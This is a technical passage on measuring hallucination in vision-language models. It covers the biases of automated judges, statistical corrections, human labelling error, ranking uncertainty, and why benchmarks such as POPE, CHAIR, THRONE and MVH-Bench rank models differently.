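Automated judges have improved greatly since 2023, but they can still grade models unevenly. When Wang, Cui and colleagues regraded all the answers on PVFH-Bench with GPT-5.4-mini instead of Qwen3.5-Flash, most models' overall scores changed by less than a point, but Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.55 points and fell from second place to fourth. On the hardest questions, which assume that the picture contains an object when it only contains something similar, Seed-2.0-Lite's score fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. It often denied that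 the object was there and then described its position anyway, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted such answers less often than Qwen3.5-Flash did.

The validation with 200 answers could not have revealed this problem. Only 50 of the answers were to the hardest questions, or about five per model if the sample was spread evenly across the ten models. Agreement on those 50 was 92%, lower than on any other type of question.

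On the chart benchmark, the judge, GPT-4o, gave GPT-5.2 a score 25.6 points lower than people did, but gave Gemma 3 27B a score 9.4 points lower. The gap between the two models was therefore 16 points larger in people's scores than in the judge's. Correcting every model's score by the average error of 15 points would not remove this distortion.

### Correcting a measured rate

If people have labelled enough answers to estimate the judge's errors, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

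$$\theta = \frac{m-a}{s-a}$$

Epidemiologists use this calculation, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives 20% for both model A, (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), and model B, (16 − 5)/(60 − 5).

The correction works only with error rates that apply to the model being evaluated. If a researcher pooled the labels from both models and used the average catch rate of 75%, the corrected rates would be 24.3% for model A and 15.7% for model B. The false gap would widen from 6 points to nearly 9.

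Correcting a weak judge's measured rates can give impossible results. Across the three models combined, HaELM caught 45% of the hallucinated descriptions and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. Using these averages to correct its measured hallucination rates gives 65% for mPLUG-Owl, −55% for LLaVA and 130% for MiniGPT-4. The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is only 20 percentage points here, so any inaccuracy is magnified.

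A more precise method is available if people have labelled a random sample of a model's own answers. They work out what share of the flagged answers really contain a hallucination, and what share of the passed answers do. For model B, these shares are 75% and about 9.5%. The judge flagged 16% of all answers and passed 84%, so

$$\theta = 0.16 \times 0.75 + 0.84 \times 0.095 \approx 0.20$$

With 200 human-labelled answers and a very large number scored by the judge, this estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so the judge adds only a little information. For model A, where the judge is more accurate, the margin is 3.2 points.

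A few dozen labels per model are enough to identify a judge that is as bad as HaELM, but not to correct a subtle bias. In a random sample of 50 of model B's answers, only about ten would contain a hallucination, and an estimate of how often the judge catches hallucinations, based on those ten, could be off by 30 percentage points. Labelling extra answers that the judge flagged gives a better estimate of its false alarms, but its misses can be found only among the answers it passed, so a limited labelling budget needs to cover both groups.

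### What human labels can't settle

Human raters also make mistakes, which can lower the metric's measured accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and a rater labels each answer correctly 97% of the time. The rater misses one or two of the 50 but also wrongly marks about 28 of the 950 clean answers. Measured against these labels, a flawless metric would seem to catch only 63% of hallucinations. Labels need to be more accurate when hallucinations are rarer.

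How much people disagree with each other gives an idea of how much error to expect. The two medical evaluators disagreed on 4% of the labels for final answers and 7 to 9% of the labels for explanation steps. On the 39 chart descriptions that two people scored independently, their scores differed by an average of 7.6 points out of 100. They still agreed closely on which descriptions were better (a correlation of 0.92), so much of the difference probably comes from how strictly each person graded.

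Studies with one annotator cannot estimate agreement between annotators. PVFH-Bench had one annotator, who did not see the judge's verdicts. In the traffic-sign study, the only annotator was the paper's first author, who had written the labelling rules and could see which system had produced each answer. Noe and colleagues acknowledge that independent annotators would be better. The chest X-ray study had two annotators, both co-authors with training in clinical informatics, who resolved their disagreements by discussion.

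Human raters may also be least reliable on long descriptions of crowded scenes, where automated judges most need checking. Raters can easily overlook a false detail, or reject a true one because it is barely visible, like the people behind glass that MSCOCO's workers missed. Checking each claim separately reduces the first risk, and letting annotators enlarge the image reduces the second.

Rechecking the answers on which the metric and the human raters disagree is a common way to find labelling mistakes, but it can only raise the measured agreement because it misses errors that both made. Annotators should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the metric and all the raters agreed.

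## Comparing results across benchmarks

Two metrics can each agree well with human raters and still rank the same models differently. The benchmarks may measure different errors, the models may differ in how readily they answer "yes" or name an object, or the difference in rankings may be due to chance. Chance is the easiest to check, because a rough check needs only the scores and the number of questions.

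### How much of a ranking is chance

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers contains a hallucination, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured rate of 30% on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 20.8% to 39.2%. On the 3,000 questions in one version of POPE, the interval is 28.4% to 31.6%. If two models with rates near 30% answered separate sets of questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points with 96 questions each, or 2.3 points with 3,000 each.

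Models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap in accuracy. If there are $d$ of these and the two accuracies are close, the margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{d}/n$. In one of Lee's POPE comparisons, two models gave the same answer to 96.5% of 3,000 questions and differed on 105. The margin is 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 if the models had answered separate sets of questions. The true margin is probably a little wider, because POPE asks six questions about each image and errors on the same image tend to be correlated.

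Ranks are often less certain than the scores behind them. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 27 teams built software to mark hallucinated passages in the answers of vision-language models. The contest ranks hallucination detectors rather than the models that hallucinate, but the statistical problem is the same. The organisers drew new test sets at random, with replacement, from the roughly 1,200 English answers and ranked the teams again on each set. Across 25,000 draws, the top team in English had an average rank of 2.9 and a 95% interval from 1st to 10th place. In Chinese, the top team's 95% interval ran from 1st to 7th.

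The choice of test answers also affected the ranking. Vázquez and colleagues compared the ranking on randomly chosen model answers with the ranking on errors that people wrote deliberately. The rank correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on language and metric. Part of the difference is due to chance, since each subset had only 350 to 400 answers per language.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

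### When a model becomes slower to say yes

Chance cannot explain the results for RLAIF-V, one of the versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that developers trained to hallucinate less. Its CHAIRi is 11 points better than the original model's, but its POPE accuracy is 3.4 to 5.6 points worse. The accuracies and yes-rates that Lee reports make it possible to calculate what changed. These are the results for captions and for POPE's adversarial version:

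| Model | CHAIRi | Caption recall | POPE accuracy | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 8.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 66.3% | 2.9% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 84.8% | 77.1% | 7.5% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 8.6% |

RLAIF-V hallucinates less on POPE too. It answers yes for a third as many absent objects as the original model, but it misses many more of the objects that are present, and POPE's accuracy counts both kinds of error. On both benchmarks, RLAIF-V reports fewer absent objects and fewer real ones.

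Lee also tested whether RLAIF-V had become worse at telling present objects from absent ones. A model normally answers yes when it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Lee made the original model more cautious by requiring

$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) > c$$

and raising $c$ until its yes-rate matched RLAIF-V's. Lee chose $c$ on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The original model's accuracy was then within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's on all three versions of POPE, and the two gave the same answer to about 97% of the questions. Across all four trained models in the main study, the largest difference was 0.8 points. RLAIF-V's lower accuracy on POPE therefore seems to come almost entirely from its reluctance to say yes.

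That reluctance can still matter to users. Someone who asks whether there is a car in the road would get a wrong "no" more often from RLAIF-V than from the original model.

CHAIR-DPO shows that a model can mention fewer objects in its captions without becoming less likely to say yes when asked whether an object is present. Its captions name even fewer of the real objects than RLAIF-V's do, but when asked directly, it recognises almost as many as the original model. A good CHAIR score gives little indication of which of these changes a developer has made.

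### Free descriptions and direct questions

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared free descriptions with direct questions across 11 open models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model described 5,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail. Small language models then read each description and answered, for each of the 80 categories, whether it implied that an object of that category was in the image. Unlike CHAIR's word matching, this method takes context into account.

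Three language models each answered three wordings of the question. THRONE uses a verdict only if all nine answers agree. It compares the verdicts with MSCOCO's labels and computes precision $P$ and recall $R$ for each category. The main score gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

In a check against human judgement, 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE reported were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

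The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2. The THRONE paper's abstract calls the two kinds of hallucination these benchmarks measure "often anti-correlated", but 0.2 is a weak positive correlation, and with 11 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. When Kaul and colleagues asked every model about all 80 categories in all 5,000 images, the correlation with THRONE rose to 0.4.

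They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, because the models' F1 scores fell sharply on this complete version (from 86.1 to 69.7 for LLaVA-1.5). But most of the added questions concern absent objects, which lowers precision even if the model is no more likely to hallucinate on each one. LLaVA-1.5's published precision and recall imply that it answered yes for about 20% of absent objects on POPE. If a typical photograph shows three of the 80 categories, the rate on the complete version is only about 2%. POPE therefore misses many hallucinations but overstates the rate per question, since it concentrates on plausible objects.

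Kaul and colleagues also found that newer models improved on POPE but did slightly worse on THRONE than their predecessors. THRONE's own results on a second photo dataset, Objects365, complicate this finding:

| Older → newer model | THRONE on MSCOCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 → v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
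| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

None of the newer models did worse on Objects365. LLaVA-1.5 ranked ninth of 11 on MSCOCO but second on Objects365. THRONE reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two datasets after dropping one outlier, but the correlation for the main scores is about 0.70 with all 11 models included. The rankings therefore depend partly on which photographs are used. The claim that progress in answering questions about images does not carry over to describing them rests on weak evidence as a result.

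Kaul and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5's scores on both THRONE and POPE by training it to list present and absent objects before answering. Its THRONE score rose from 66.8 to 84.1, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. The lists came partly from MSCOCO's labels, so the gains may be smaller for objects that MSCOCO doesn't label.

Unreliable tests also lower the correlation between benchmarks. If two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the abilities they measure correlate at $r_{\text{true}}$, the expected correlation between their scores is

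$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Yan and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 for POPE and 0.53 for AMBER's captions when they reworded the questions. With these values, the expected correlation between the two benchmarks would be 0.44 even if they measured the same thing. With the correlations from repeating each test with new random seeds, it would be 0.97. A researcher who relies on the repetition figures could therefore take a low correlation between the benchmarks as proof that they measure separate errors, when the wording of the questions might explain it. The calculation is rough, because negating POPE's questions is a severe change and the formula assumes that wording affects the two tests independently.

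Comparing individual statements avoids some of these problems. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) took claims from LLaVA-1.5-7B's own descriptions and asked the model whether each was true. When it answered no, the original claim was a hallucination 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. The model's answers to direct questions can therefore expose errors in its descriptions. These figures don't show how many hallucinations the method misses, and it would catch few in a model that answers yes to almost every question.

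### Does grounding training help?

*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested the claim that grounding training reduces hallucination, which had been supported mainly by results on yes/no questions. Grounding training teaches a model to connect words with regions of an image. In one kind of task, the model locates an object from a description, such as "the red cup on the left", or describes a marked region. In another, it writes captions that include the coordinates of each object. The researchers trained four models with and without these tasks and kept the rest of the training the same.

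The effect of the first kind on POPE depended on which absent objects the questions named. These are the accuracies for the model built on Llama-3:

| Training | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding | 86.9% | 81.7% | 75.8% |
| With region descriptions | 84.1% | 81.9% | 79.9% |

Grounding appears to help on the adversarial version and hurt on the random version, so the conclusion depends on which version is run. All four models showed this pattern on MSCOCO and on two sets of questions from Objects365. Grounding would produce this pattern if it made models more reluctant to say yes. Models rarely report a random absent object, so caution prevents few errors on the random version and loses some correct answers. It prevents more errors when the absent objects are plausible. Comparing yes-rates with and without grounding would test this explanation.

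The researchers also evaluated free captions with a version of CHAIR that matches objects by meaning, and with FaithScore, which checks each claim. On Objects365, adding both kinds of grounding to the Llama-3 model lowered CHAIRi from 14.5% to 12.5%, but the share of supported claims also fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0%. For the Vicuna-based model, CHAIRi rose from 12.4% to 12.6%, while the share of supported claims improved from 88.8% to 90.2%. The effects were not consistent across models or metrics, so the researchers' conclusion that grounding has little or no effect is reasonable. They trained on less data than many developers use, so an effect might appear with more data.

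Making the models include coordinates in their captions did reduce hallucination slightly on Objects365, but the captions also named fewer of the labelled objects.

### Mixing up two views

A benchmark can also rank models differently because it tests a separate skill. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced MVH-Bench, which has 4,800 questions about pairs of images showing one scene from different viewpoints. It tests for two kinds of error. A model may confuse two people, for example by saying that the person in white holds a watering can when the person in black does, or it may describe the wrong view. The total score is the sum of ten accuracy figures and can reach 1,000.

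| Model | POPE accuracy | CHAIRi | MVH: right person or object | MVH: right view | MVH total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 8.8% | 237 | 142 | 379 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.4% | 11.1% | 201 | 173 | 373 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8% | 13.1% | 232 | 258 | 490 |

Park and colleagues take the different rankings as a sign that MVH-Bench captures a distinct failure. The rankings alone are weak evidence because, with only three models, the worst on POPE would come first on MVH-Bench one time in three by chance. The breakdown of the scores is more convincing. InternVL3-8B was slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at choosing the right person or object, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's entire lead comes from questions about the right view.

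Answering style explains at most part of that lead. InternVL3-8B leaned towards answering yes. On yes/no questions about views, 72% of its errors were false yes answers, compared with 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But on multiple-choice questions about views, where this tendency can't affect the score, InternVL3-8B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the totals varied by only a few points between repeated runs.

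The wording of the questions is harder to rule out. Rewording the questions in a smaller validation set lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total by 56 points and raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by 11, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead. InternVL3-8B's weakness on questions about views may also have been temporary, since the next version, InternVL3.5-8B, raised the score on them from 142 to 291.

### Different tests under one name

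Before explaining why two papers disagree, a reader should check that they ran the same test. For CHAIR, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) limits captions to 140 tokens, which can improve the score, while Lee allows 512. For HallusionBench, Cui and colleagues report accuracy over all questions instead of the much stricter question-pair accuracy. For AMBER, they report average accuracy, which does not measure hallucination in captions.

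Comparisons between companies face the same problem. The developers of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 report HallusionBench scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, separates "factual hallucinations" from "input hallucinations", according to a summary titled *Honesty & Hallucinations*. A test of factual hallucination measures whether a model invents facts about the world, so a good result would not show that the model describes photographs accurately. Even when two companies report scores on the same visual benchmark, the scores are comparable only if both companies used the same metric, prompt, reasoning settings and judge.

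### When disagreement is no defect

Benchmarks that measure different errors should sometimes rank models differently. A model can be good at recognising objects and poor at keeping track of which view a question refers to, and a single ranking would hide this. But a low correlation with POPE alone does not show that a new benchmark measures something distinct, because a benchmark with random labels would also correlate poorly with POPE.

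Benchmark developers first need to show that their labels are correct and their scores reliable. Wang, Cui and colleagues checked a sample of the labels in PVFH-Bench and found that 95.3% of the "present" labels and 99.1% of the "absent" labels were correct. This supports the accuracy of the labels, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures a separate kind of hallucination.

One way to test a supposed cause of an error is to change only that cause. Park and colleagues had written questions with false details taken from elsewhere in the images. When they replaced these with details that appeared in neither image, scores rose substantially, which suggests that models had been mixing up details that were present in the images. The new details may instead have been easier to reject.

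Psychologists have a more general test, which compares two traits using two methods. Scores for the same error should agree across question formats, and they should agree more than scores for different errors in the same format. Otherwise, the benchmark may mainly measure how a model handles that format. The accuracies that Park and colleagues publish for 15 models allow this calculation:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
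|---|---|
| Right view: yes/no and multiple choice | 0.76 |
| Right person or object: yes/no and multiple choice | 0.48 |
| Yes/no: right view and right person or object | 0.45 |
| Multiple choice: right view and right person or object | 0.16 |

The evidence is good for questions about the right view, where the two formats agree fairly well. It is weaker for questions about the right person or object, where changing the format alters the ranking about as much as changing the type of error does in the yes/no questions. GPT-4o ranked first of 15 models on those yes/no questions but 14th on the multiple-choice ones. Its wrong answers were usually "neither", so its low rank partly reflects caution. All four correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 15 models, and the correlation of 0.16 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.6. The correlations also compare only the two halves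 of MVH-Bench with each other. Showing that either half is distinct from POPE would require POPE scores for many more than three models.
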